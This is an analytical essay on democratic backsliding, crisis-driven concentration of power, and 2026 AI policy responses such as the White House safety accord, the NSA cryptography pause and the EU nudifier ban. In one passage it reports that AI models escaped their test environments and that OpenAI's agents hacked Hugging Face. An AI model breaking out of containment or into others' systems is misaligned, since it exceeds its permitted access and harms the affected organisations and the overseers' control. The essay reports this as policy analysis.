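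Turkey is one of Bermeo's main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and changed the penal code in 2004 so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing controversial subjects. In 2010 a referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the judiciary, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. Another law let the intelligence agency collect data from any organisation without a court's permission. Voters or an elected parliament approved each of these changes.

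Bermeo argues that slow slides toward authoritarianism often lack "the bright spark that ignites an effective call to action". Changes to district boundaries or electoral commissions are too technical to draw large protests, and the government can dismiss the judges and journalists who object as special interests. But she also notes that leaders tend to expand their power this way where a majority already supports them, so people may notice the steps and approve of them.

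Varol (2015), in *Stealth Authoritarianism*, describes leaders who entrench themselves using the kinds of law that healthy democracies also have. They sue a newspaper for libel instead of closing it, or adopt surveillance laws against terrorism and use them to discredit opponents. Each measure is easy to defend on its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that defenders of democracy have prepared for obvious threats, such as violent takeovers, but often disagree about how to respond to threats that look legal. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) concludes from sixteen cases that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions".

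### Is it safer to start small or to start big?

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, explain why a leader might start small. In their model, voters oppose authoritarian rule but cannot tell which of two kinds of leader they have. An "ideologue" wants more authority only to pass policies, while a "closet autocrat" also wants power for its own sake. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, set out a simple version with three quantities:

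- ρ is the size of the leader's reform, from 0 to 1. A larger reform allows a bigger change in policy.
- β is the change in policy that voters want.
- α is the chance that the leader is a closet autocrat.

Both kinds of leader change policy as much as the reform allows, so the policy change is also ρ. Voters lose (ρ − β)² because the policy differs from the one they want, and a further ρ² if the leader is an autocrat. If they replace the leader, policy does not change and they lose β². They therefore keep the leader as long as

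(ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β/(1 + α).

If β = 0.3 and α = 0.2, voters will accept a reform of up to 0.5. Both kinds of leader propose exactly 0.5, so voters can't tell from the proposal which kind they have. They lose 0.04 under an ideologue and 0.29 under an autocrat, an average of 0.09, the same as they would lose by replacing the leader. Accepting the reform is therefore reasonable, but one time in five the leader will turn out to be an autocrat and voters will regret their choice. An autocrat does best by asking at first for no more than an ideologue would. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supported the model's predictions.

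In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato explain why a leader might begin with a large step. In their model, the leader first chooses whether to challenge a democratic norm and then how far to go. Voters judge the outcome partly by comparing it with what the challenge led them to expect. A voter's verdict is *u* + η(*u* − *e*), where *u* is the value of the outcome to the voter, *e* is the value the voter expected, and η is the weight of relief or disappointment.

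Suppose a voter values respect for the norm at 0, a full attack at −1 and a partial retreat at −0.2. After the challenge, the voter thinks a full attack and a retreat are equally likely, so the expected value is *e* = −0.6. If η = 1 and the leader retreats, the voter's verdict is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. The verdict would have been 0 if the leader had left the norm alone, and −1.4 after a full attack. The leader therefore gains by challenging the norm and retreating, even though the voter dislikes everything the leader did. This tactic works only if voters are unsure what the leader will do, because voters who were sure of a retreat would feel no relief.

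Grillo and Prato give the example of Matteo Salvini, who in 2018 defied the Italian president over the choice of a finance minister. A less controversial candidate got the job, and Salvini's approval rating rose by nine points during the clash. One explanation is that voters were relieved by the less controversial choice, but some may simply have liked the confrontation.

### When does voting a leader out stop working?

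Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask why people who will suffer from backsliding do not react in time. Their model includes the chance, φ, that a leader stays in office even after voters reject them. It starts at 0, and each act of backsliding raises it to a random value between its current level and 1. If all values in that range are equally likely, each step on average halves the chance that voters can still remove the leader, to 50% after one step, 12.5% after three and about 3% after five. Each step therefore lowers *r*, the chance that a late response succeeds, but no single step makes removal impossible.

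Voters in this model care about democracy because it lets them choose better leaders later. They may knowingly give up some of their ability to do so if they much prefer the current leader to the alternative. If voters would reject the leader regardless, the leader has nothing to lose by backsliding. Luo and Przeworski conclude that democracy is safest when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters.

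### Six steps and six chances to vote

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested how voters react to a series of transgressions. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor of their own state. The governor belonged to their party and shared their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor early in a recall election.

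Three groups read about the same six transgressions. A separate sample of 1,568 people had rated how much each would harm democracy. From mildest to most severe, they were:

1. Barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan organisations that help run elections
2. Supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates
3. Banning rallies in the state capital by extremists from the opposing party
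4. Ruling by executive order when the opposing party's legislators did not pass the governor's plans
5. Signing a redistricting plan that gave the governor's party extra seats
6. Proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission

One group saw them in rising order of severity, another in falling order, and a third in the irregular order 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1. A fourth group read about a governor who did controversial but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget. The table compares the groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

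| What the governor did | Extra likelihood of a first vote for removal in any period, compared with the controversial governor | Never voted for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Transgressions, rising severity | 37% (24 to 52%) | 18–19% |
| Transgressions, falling severity | 81% (63 to 101%) | 18–19% |
| Transgressions, irregular order | 43% (29 to 59%) | 18–19% |
| Controversial but democratic actions | – | 40% |

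The order of the transgressions affected how soon people turned against the governor, but had little effect on how many eventually did. When the most severe transgression came first, 52% voted for removal at once, and 68% had done so by the second step. When the mildest came first, 30% voted for removal at once, and 46% had done so by the second step. Over all six periods, respondents were 32% more likely (20 to 45%) to vote for removal in any given period when the transgressions went from most to least severe than when they went from least to most severe.

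The delay could make a governor much harder to remove outside the experiment. Under the rising order, it took at least three steps before a majority had voted for removal. If each step halved the chance of removing the governor, waiting from the first step to the third would cut that chance from 50% to 12.5%.

These results favour starting small over starting big, but they do not show that a leader needs a careful plan. The irregular order protected the governor about as well as the rising one, which Yeung had predicted would work best. The estimated difference of 4.4% could easily be due to chance. One possible reason for the result is that abolishing the election commission alarms people whenever it happens. It came first in the falling order, fifth in the irregular one and last in the rising one. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a severe start from that of this particular proposal.

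The experiment tests Grillo and Prato's idea only loosely, because the leader they describe partly backs down, while Yeung's governor kept committing new transgressions. Many respondents had also voted for removal before the governor could benefit from any relief.

More than 80% of respondents in each transgression group voted at least once to remove a governor from their own side, but 60% also voted at least once to remove the governor who was merely controversial. The transgressions therefore added about 21 percentage points. Voting for removal was also easy, since no opposing candidate would take over and reverse the policies that respondents liked. In earlier experiments where people had to choose between candidates, they were much less willing to punish their own party.

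The experiment's biggest limitation is that respondents saw every transgression, one after another, in plain and neutral language. They didn't have to discover the redistricting plan themselves or hear the governor call it a reform, and they could still vote for a recall whatever the governor did. The experiment therefore measures how much people tolerate transgressions they know about, more than whether they notice them.

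### Do people recognise the groundwork?

*The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton 2022) comes closer to testing whether people notice. In an online experiment with 2,914 American adults, one group read that a party in another state had passed a law allowing the legislature to review the vote count and accept or reject election results. A second group also read that the party then lost its majority, claimed with very little evidence that the election had been rigged, and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about an action that did not threaten democracy.

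Among people who read only about the law, 64.8% saw a threat to democracy, compared with 75.1% of those who also read about its use and 43.8% of the control group. Clayton emphasises the ten-point gap between the first two figures and the 44.5% support for the law. But reading about the law alone produced two-thirds of the increase over the control group, so many people can recognise a dangerous rule before anyone abuses it, if someone shows it to them.

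In practice, politicians also defend such rules. In a second experiment, Clayton found that people saw less of a threat when a politician said the law would strengthen democracy. But such justifications had little effect in later experiments in the United States and Poland. None of these studies tested whether people would learn about the law at all.

### Hungary and Turkey

*Debate: Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that, over the past century, democracies that backslid have survived more often than they have broken down. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, adds that recent leaders have been no better at entrenching themselves than earlier ones. In Hungary and Turkey, two of the longest recent cases, the latest national elections had opposite outcomes.

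Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. Fidesz added seats to the country's top court, changed how judges were nominated and appointed loyalists. It also wrote election rules that magnified the largest party's lead, so that 45% of the vote was enough for two-thirds of the seats in 2014. Fidesz won again in 2018 and 2022.

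Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost heavily in April 2026. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing from the pro-democracy group D-Hub, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.3% of the vote and Fidesz 36.7%, on a turnout of 79%. Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, or 71%, helped by the same electoral rules that had magnified Orbán's earlier victories.

A scandal had helped start this response. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. She resigned, and Magyar, until then a Fidesz insider, broke publicly with the party. It is hard to imagine Magyar's rise without the scandal, although it came 26 months before the election and so falls just outside the two-year limit used to define a trigger for the American laws.

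Magyar then visited more than 700 towns and villages, and his supporters set up over 2,500 local groups. These groups probably also showed people who disliked the government how many of their neighbours agreed. D-Hub reports that he concentrated on bread-and-butter issues. Many voters may therefore have been rejecting corruption and poor living standards more than the capture of the courts.

Turkish voters have also punished their government. In 2019 the authorities annulled the opposition's narrow victory in the election for mayor of Istanbul. Ekrem İmamoğlu won the repeat election, and his lead grew from about 14,000 votes to about 800,000. Annulling an election is an unusually clear transgression, so it can serve as a focal point. But Erdoğan won the presidency again in May 2023 with 52% of the vote, even though earthquakes had killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey three months earlier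 and inflation had passed 80% the previous autumn. The opposition did well in local elections in 2024. In March 2025 police arrested İmamoğlu days before his party was due to nominate him for president. Huge crowds protested, but a court sent him to jail to await trial.

*Democracy in Trouble* compares pairs of similar countries and finds that democracy survived where leaders made critical errors and broke down where they avoided such errors or softened the consequences. Hungary fits the first pattern. Turkey fits the second only if Erdoğan softened the consequences of high inflation, but almost any leader who survives a mistake can be said to have softened its consequences.

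The two countries differed more clearly in how they treated the government's main challenger. Turkish courts could jail Erdoğan's strongest rival. Hungarian authorities wanted to prosecute Magyar, but he had immunity as a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift it in October 2025. The European Union had also frozen billions of euros in funds for Hungary. Turkey and Hungary differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which difference mattered most, but it suggests that a late response is more likely to work if some institution remains outside the government's control.

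Hungary also shows how much remains to be done after an election. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele (2026) considers undoing the damage harder than defeating Orbán. In *Ungarn*, Heitzer (2026) describes Magyar dismantling the old system with its own tools and forcing out Orbán's appointees, including the president. Carothers (2026) sees energetic progress despite some stumbles in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*. Voters have shown they can replace the people in charge, but for now the new government holds the same kind of two-thirds majority that made Orbán so powerful. It has promised a new constitution, which it says it will put to a referendum.

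### Cameras that recognise cars

Surveillance can also spread through small, legal steps. Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, supplies police with cameras that photograph passing cars. Its software reads number plates and recognises each car's make, colour and details such as bumper stickers. Towns bought the cameras mainly to catch car thieves and other criminals, often with little public debate. Flock also let police departments share their data with each other. By 2025 it was operating in about 5,000 communities, and an officer in one town could search cameras across much of the country, although no legislature had voted to create a national network.

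Civil liberties groups had warned about this for years. Denver's city council rejected an extension of its contract with Flock in early May 2025, but most of the response came after journalists revealed how police were using the network. Later that month, the news site 404 Media reported on search logs that researchers had obtained through a public-records request to police in Danville, Illinois. The logs included more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or that appeared to concern immigration. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock, but it could ask local officers to run searches on its behalf.

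Two days later, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Documents published that October showed deputies had opened a "death investigation" of the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging the woman.

The response was fairly quick but mostly local. Austin, Texas, let its contract with Flock expire at the end of June. In August an Illinois audit found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to the state's data despite a law restricting such use. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies, and the Illinois towns of Evanston and Oak Park cancelled their contracts. By February 2026 NPR had counted at least 30 places that had ended contracts or switched off their cameras since the start of 2025.

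This response was set off by evidence that police had used the network for immigration enforcement and to find a woman after an abortion, not by the network's growth. Many residents of these places strongly opposed both uses. The evidence existed because search logs recorded who had searched and why. Without the logs, only the officer who made a search would have known about it.

The case supports the idea that many people resist a slow expansion of state power only after a scandal, although Denver's council acted before the reports. It also shows that a scattered response may change little. Thirty places are 0.6% of 5,000. Denver's mayor later kept the cameras running under a free extension that did not need the council's approval. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. A town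 that cancels its contract takes its own cameras out of the network, but police can still find its residents' cars when the residents drive through a town that has kept its cameras.

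## Do crises disperse power or concentrate it?

In an emergency, people want somebody to act at once, and those who can do so usually have a good deal of power already. The response to a disaster or scandal therefore may not restrain concentrated power.

### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew through a "ratchet". In a war or depression, it takes on emergency powers. When the crisis passes, it gives up only some of them, and the next crisis adds more. Higgs thought that officials hide the cost of an emergency by giving orders instead of raising taxes, for example by conscripting soldiers instead of paying enough to attract volunteers. New agencies, and the people who benefit from them, then defend what they have. The public also gets used to a government that does more, which resembles a shifting baseline.

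The First World War is one of Higgs's main cases. Federal spending rose from $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at about $2.9 billion a year in the mid-1920s. The top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, then fell to 25% by 1925. Higgs cared more about the government's powers than about money, and the government revived some wartime powers after years of disuse. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for several days, relying on a 1917 law against trading with the enemy.

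The main criticism of Higgs is that government might have grown anyway. Suppose a government spends 100 a year and would have increased its budget by 3% a year without a crisis. A five-year war raises spending to 200, and afterwards it falls to 120. That is 20 more than before the war, but spending would have reached 116 in peacetime, so the war accounts for only 4 of the increase. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet the economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht estimate that its government's spending grew from about 10% of national output in 1913 to 60% in 1980, while American spending grew from 7.5% to 31%. Something other than war can make governments grow, although that doesn't rule out a ratchet in the United States. Higgs accepted that a crisis alone is not enough to expand government. He found little expansion in the depression of the 1890s, and thought this was because most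 leaders still believed in limited government.

The size of a government also doesn't show how concentrated its power is. A pension programme may be expensive and leave officials little discretion, while a secret power to search people's records costs almost nothing, so the 1917 law is better evidence of concentration than the budget figures. Wars have also spread power. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30, almost tripling the electorate from 7.7 million to 21.4 million. A state that had needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers had good reason to share power with them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about automation, a government in a future war might not have that reason.

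### Emergency powers after September 11

The laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a good test of the ratchet, because Congress set expiry dates for some of the new powers. It set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, so that it could reconsider them in calmer times. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two, along with a related power from 2004, lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks. One of them had been the NSA's legal basis for the phone-records programme that Snowden exposed. The powers receded slowly and only in part, as Higgs's theory predicts.

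Three days after the attacks, Congress also authorised military force against those responsible, in about 60 words. Later presidents relied on that authorisation to fight groups that did not exist in 2001.

The intelligence agencies failed to prevent the September 11 attacks, yet they came out of the crisis with more authority and, within a decade, more than twice the money. In the 1970s, by contrast, a Senate committee under Frank Church documented how the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had spied on Americans, and in 1978 Congress required a special court's permission for most wiretaps in the United States that sought foreign intelligence. Americans blamed the agencies for the 1970s scandals but mainly blamed foreign terrorists for the 2001 attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the scandals came after Watergate and the Vietnam War, when trust in government was low and no recent attack had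 made people fear another.

### How busts favour the strong

An economic crisis can concentrate corporate power without anyone passing a law. After the Panic of 1893, roughly a quarter of American railway mileage was run by bankrupt companies. J. P. Morgan and other bankers reorganised the failed lines, often through a voting trust, in which shareholders handed their votes to a few trustees for several years. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's mileage.

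The Panic of 1907 helped Morgan again. A brokerage firm was close to failing, and much of its collateral was stock in Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad, a steel company with large reserves of ore. Morgan proposed that US Steel, which he had created and which already dominated the industry, buy the company. US Steel's executives went to see President Theodore Roosevelt before the stock market opened, and he told them he would not object. The Justice Department challenged the purchase in court four years later, but the Supreme Court ruled for US Steel in 1920. The reforms that followed the panic did not undo the deal.

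Modern law still makes exceptions for emergencies. A US bank generally cannot buy another if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but this limit does not apply when the other bank is failing. JPMorgan Chase was already above 10% when it bought First Republic in May 2023. In an emergency, the alternative to a merger may be a collapse, so officials approve deals they would otherwise block.

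In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns that dominant AI firms could absorb their rivals in a railway-style bust unless regulators act first. The danger is plausible because AI developers differ so much in how long they could survive without investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft make large profits from other businesses, and they rent out the computing power on which smaller developers depend. A developer that could no longer pay its bills might have to sell itself to the company that rents it computing power.

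A bust can also help newcomers. After 2000, many companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and the cheap capacity they left behind helped later internet firms grow. A glut of cheap AI chips could do the same for anyone running open-weight models, although chips become obsolete much faster than cables or railway lines. If the bust came because AI was less useful than customers had expected, control of the industry would matter less than it does now.

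### Can companies open their own policy windows?

*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. The release did no sudden harm, so it is hard to fit into Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though it suits Kingdon's looser one. The paper adds a "technology stream" to Kingdon's three streams. In the paper's account, the companies control this stream and use their technological monopoly and political influence to make themselves central to policymaking.

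It makes sense that attention to a new technology would benefit its owners, since ministers who want to understand or use it have to talk to them. But OpenAI was not one of the tech giants in 2022, and its success alarmed Google. That success therefore also moved power between companies, even if OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers.

The same three researchers go further in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), arguing that a "super policy entrepreneur" can change how policy windows open as well as exploit them. Such a company is active in all of Kingdon's streams, at every stage from setting the agenda to carrying out the policy, and in many policy areas at once. In an August 2026 feature by his university, NUS, Araz Taeihagh contrasts these firms with oil and pharmaceutical companies, which mostly stick to policies that affect their own industry. He and his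 colleagues had expected more clashes between technology firms and governments, but found what he calls "symbiosis".

Khanal and colleagues present the super policy entrepreneur as an ideal type that real companies only approximate, and they accept that institutions and politics limit its influence. Companies can also be active everywhere and still lose, as when technology companies tried to influence the GDPR at every stage and still got a law they had opposed. A stronger test would be to count how often these companies get their way when a policy window opens, compared with companies that lobby on a single subject.

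Sometimes a sense of crisis is enough to change policy. In March 2023 the British government published a "pro-innovation" plan that left AI to existing regulators. Over the next few months researchers and executives warned publicly that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Cheung (2025) finds in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that this perceived threat led the government to change its approach. That November it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and launched an institute to test advanced models.

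The state gained expertise, which made it less dependent on what companies told it. But the companies gave the institute access voluntarily, and in February 2024 the government confirmed that it would not legislate yet. Cheung regards agenda-setting as a distinct kind of power in the digital era, and some of the people who set the agenda in 2023 ran the companies building the systems.

### The White House accord

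In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack set off a new push for safety measures.

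On 29 September President Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
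2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord's design resembles the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. Under that law, too, managers assess their own controls, an outside auditor checks them and a board committee oversees the auditor. But the law also created a regulator to inspect the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such regulator and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

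The companies therefore kept nearly all the control they already had. Rugaber and colleagues note that some were already taking some of the steps. The president gained a supervisory role, though it is unclear how much power it carries. He spoke of a committee of about ten people and of naming someone to oversee the agreement. He gave competition with China as a reason not to restrict the companies. He also said that models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them, which in effect concedes that the companies have the expertise. Although the incidents involved the companies' own models, Duball reports that the president listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

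Critics objected to the accord for different reasons. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, called for legal liability and regulation instead. Others worry more about competition. The signatories did not rule out turning their commitments into law, and Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that a laboratory with 40 staff could not afford the audits and documentation that a large company could. But a law limited to the most advanced models would not affect most small firms, though it could still make it harder for a new one to catch up.

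Smaller firms had already complained about the government's earlier plans for vetting advanced models before release. In August the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for such vetting with leading companies. It planned to share the details only with companies it selected, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to object to the rules.

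### The request to pause cryptography research

The companies lost some control in the other large response of late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private discussions back to the summer.

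The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices as saying that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". By then Anthropic had reportedly been holding back its cryptography research since October, and Google since November. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei is less sure that all three did, and the joint statement mentions restricted access and new safeguards but no pause.

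The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a public advisory in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. That is a strong reason to replace the weak encryption quickly, but it does not by itself justify limits on research. The argument for limits is that somebody might steal or copy the methods first, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would.

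If the rules take effect, the NSA will gain the most. It both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it could use a first look to exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. But in this case it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected. Although VandeHei approves of the cooperation, he compares the NSA's wider role in checking unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

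The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the work anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Some cryptographers from other countries feared that the US government would classify their own work and bar them from seeing it. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such findings and when.

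In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, but failed because programmers all over the world could write and share the software. In 2026 the most capable models belonged to a few American companies, so the NSA could halt much of the work by asking three of them. Concentration among companies made it easier for the state to take control. The state may not keep that advantage for long. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If the gap in cryptography is similar, that is about two-thirds of the lead Raschka measured over the best Chinese open-weight model.

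### What decides who gains

Who gains from a crisis seems to depend on who has a proposal ready, who holds the expertise, and whether people blame the powerful or outsiders.

| Crisis | Who had a proposal ready | Who held the expertise | Who got most of the blame | Who gained at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic of 1907 | Morgan | Morgan and other bankers | Speculators and weak trust companies | Morgan and US Steel |
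| Spying scandals, 1970s | Reformers in Congress | Intelligence agencies | Intelligence agencies | Congress and the courts |
| September 11 attacks | Justice Department and its allies | Intelligence agencies | Foreign terrorists | President and agencies |
| AI hacking incidents, 2026 | AI companies | AI companies | AI companies, though Trump stressed bad actors | AI companies kept control |
| Weak encryption, 2026 | NSA | NSA and AI companies | Foreign adversaries who might exploit it | NSA |

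Blaming the powerful probably disperses power only if somebody else has both a workable proposal and the authority to impose it. These few cases cannot prove that rule, but the two in which the powerful got most of the blame are consistent with it. In the 1970s the intelligence agencies knew far more about surveillance than Congress did, but they still lost some of their freedom. Congress could demand their files, and its reformers had a bill that could pass. In 2026 the AI companies kept control even though their models had caused the harm. Congress was deadlocked, Trump opposed legislation, and the White House was ready to act only on the companies' proposal.

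In the first days of a crisis, power tends to go to whoever can act immediately, as it did to Morgan in 1907. The Pujo committee could question him five years later because he did not control Congress, and it could make its case with public evidence. The NSA's restrictions are harder to judge because the evidence that might justify them is secret.

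## Which AI developments have drawn a political response so far?

If the argument about gradual change is right, we would expect governments to act on AI when it visibly hurts people, and to do little while a few companies become harder to refuse or replace. "Trigger" has the same meaning here as in the history of American antitrust, including the two-year limit. It also matters whether the response affected anyone's power, because a rule about what chatbots may say to children could save lives but leave the companies that run the chatbots as powerful as before.

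American officials at first paid little attention to AI's social harms. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 AI policy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. The overwhelming majority of the events and statistics in them concerned the economy or rivalry with other countries. The documents often mentioned ethics but seldom proposed anything specific. They all predate ChatGPT, so they show only the early American agenda.

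### The Grok images

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot, Grok. Grok also runs inside X, Musk's social network, where users could give it a woman's photo and ask for a version without her clothes. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

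The spread of Grok's images on X fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event unusually well. The harm began suddenly and fell on an identifiable group, and officials could see the images on the same site as everyone else. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

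A European ban followed because a suitable bill was already before lawmakers. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that the amendment was never meant to cover sexual deepfakes. France and Spain wanted a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without one. The Commission helped their case by admitting that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images. Negotiators agreed on the final terms in May, and the amendment came into force in July. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December. That was 11 months after the scandal, which is very fast for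 EU law.

The EU ban on AI nudifiers covers only systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and systems that predictably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Markéta Gregorová, one of the Parliament's negotiators, who expected the cost to most AI providers to be "minimal" because they already block these images. The ban limits what a few careless or predatory companies can sell, but it doesn't reduce dependence on any large company.

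"Nudification" also predated Grok. An app called DeepNude offered it in 2019, and many imitators followed, yet the AI Act of 2024 did not ban them. The harm grew for six years, one victim at a time, before Grok produced millions of images in under two weeks. But Britain's government announced plans to ban nudification tools in mid-December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, as part of a strategy on violence against women, so at least one government had decided to act while the problem was still growing slowly.

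Passing the ban has so far been easier than penalising X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, was still urging the Commission on 3 December to reach a meaningful result in its investigation. She found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X also has political support that the makers of small nudification apps lack, because the US government has been pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly.

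The new ban also lacks enforcers in much of the EU. In June, only eight of the 27 member states had named an authority to enforce the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework. The gap probably matters less for Grok than for small apps. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) explains that the amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

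### The duties that Europe postponed

The same amendment delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help control borders. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The postponed rules apply when employers, banks or officials use AI to make decisions about people who can't easily refuse. This makes them more relevant to the problem of concentrated power than the nudification ban, although they would not have reduced any company's market share.

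The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies changing the rules on the grounds that compliance was more burdensome than expected, because the technical standards companies needed and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late. *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (Vaid, 2026) reports that critics saw the changes as giving in to business. Both explanations are probably true, since the standards were late and companies had lobbied for more time.

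The popular ban may have made it easier for some members to vote for the whole package, including the unpopular delay. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green negotiator, said in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026) that her side had turned an "attempt at weakening AI rules" into a win for women and children. But not all members were persuaded. In March, 569 members backed the Parliament's negotiating position and 23 abstained, while the final text in June got 423 votes with 174 abstentions. The two votes were on different texts, so they are only roughly comparable. The delay would probably have passed without the ban, because the old deadline was weeks away and many governments were not ready for it.

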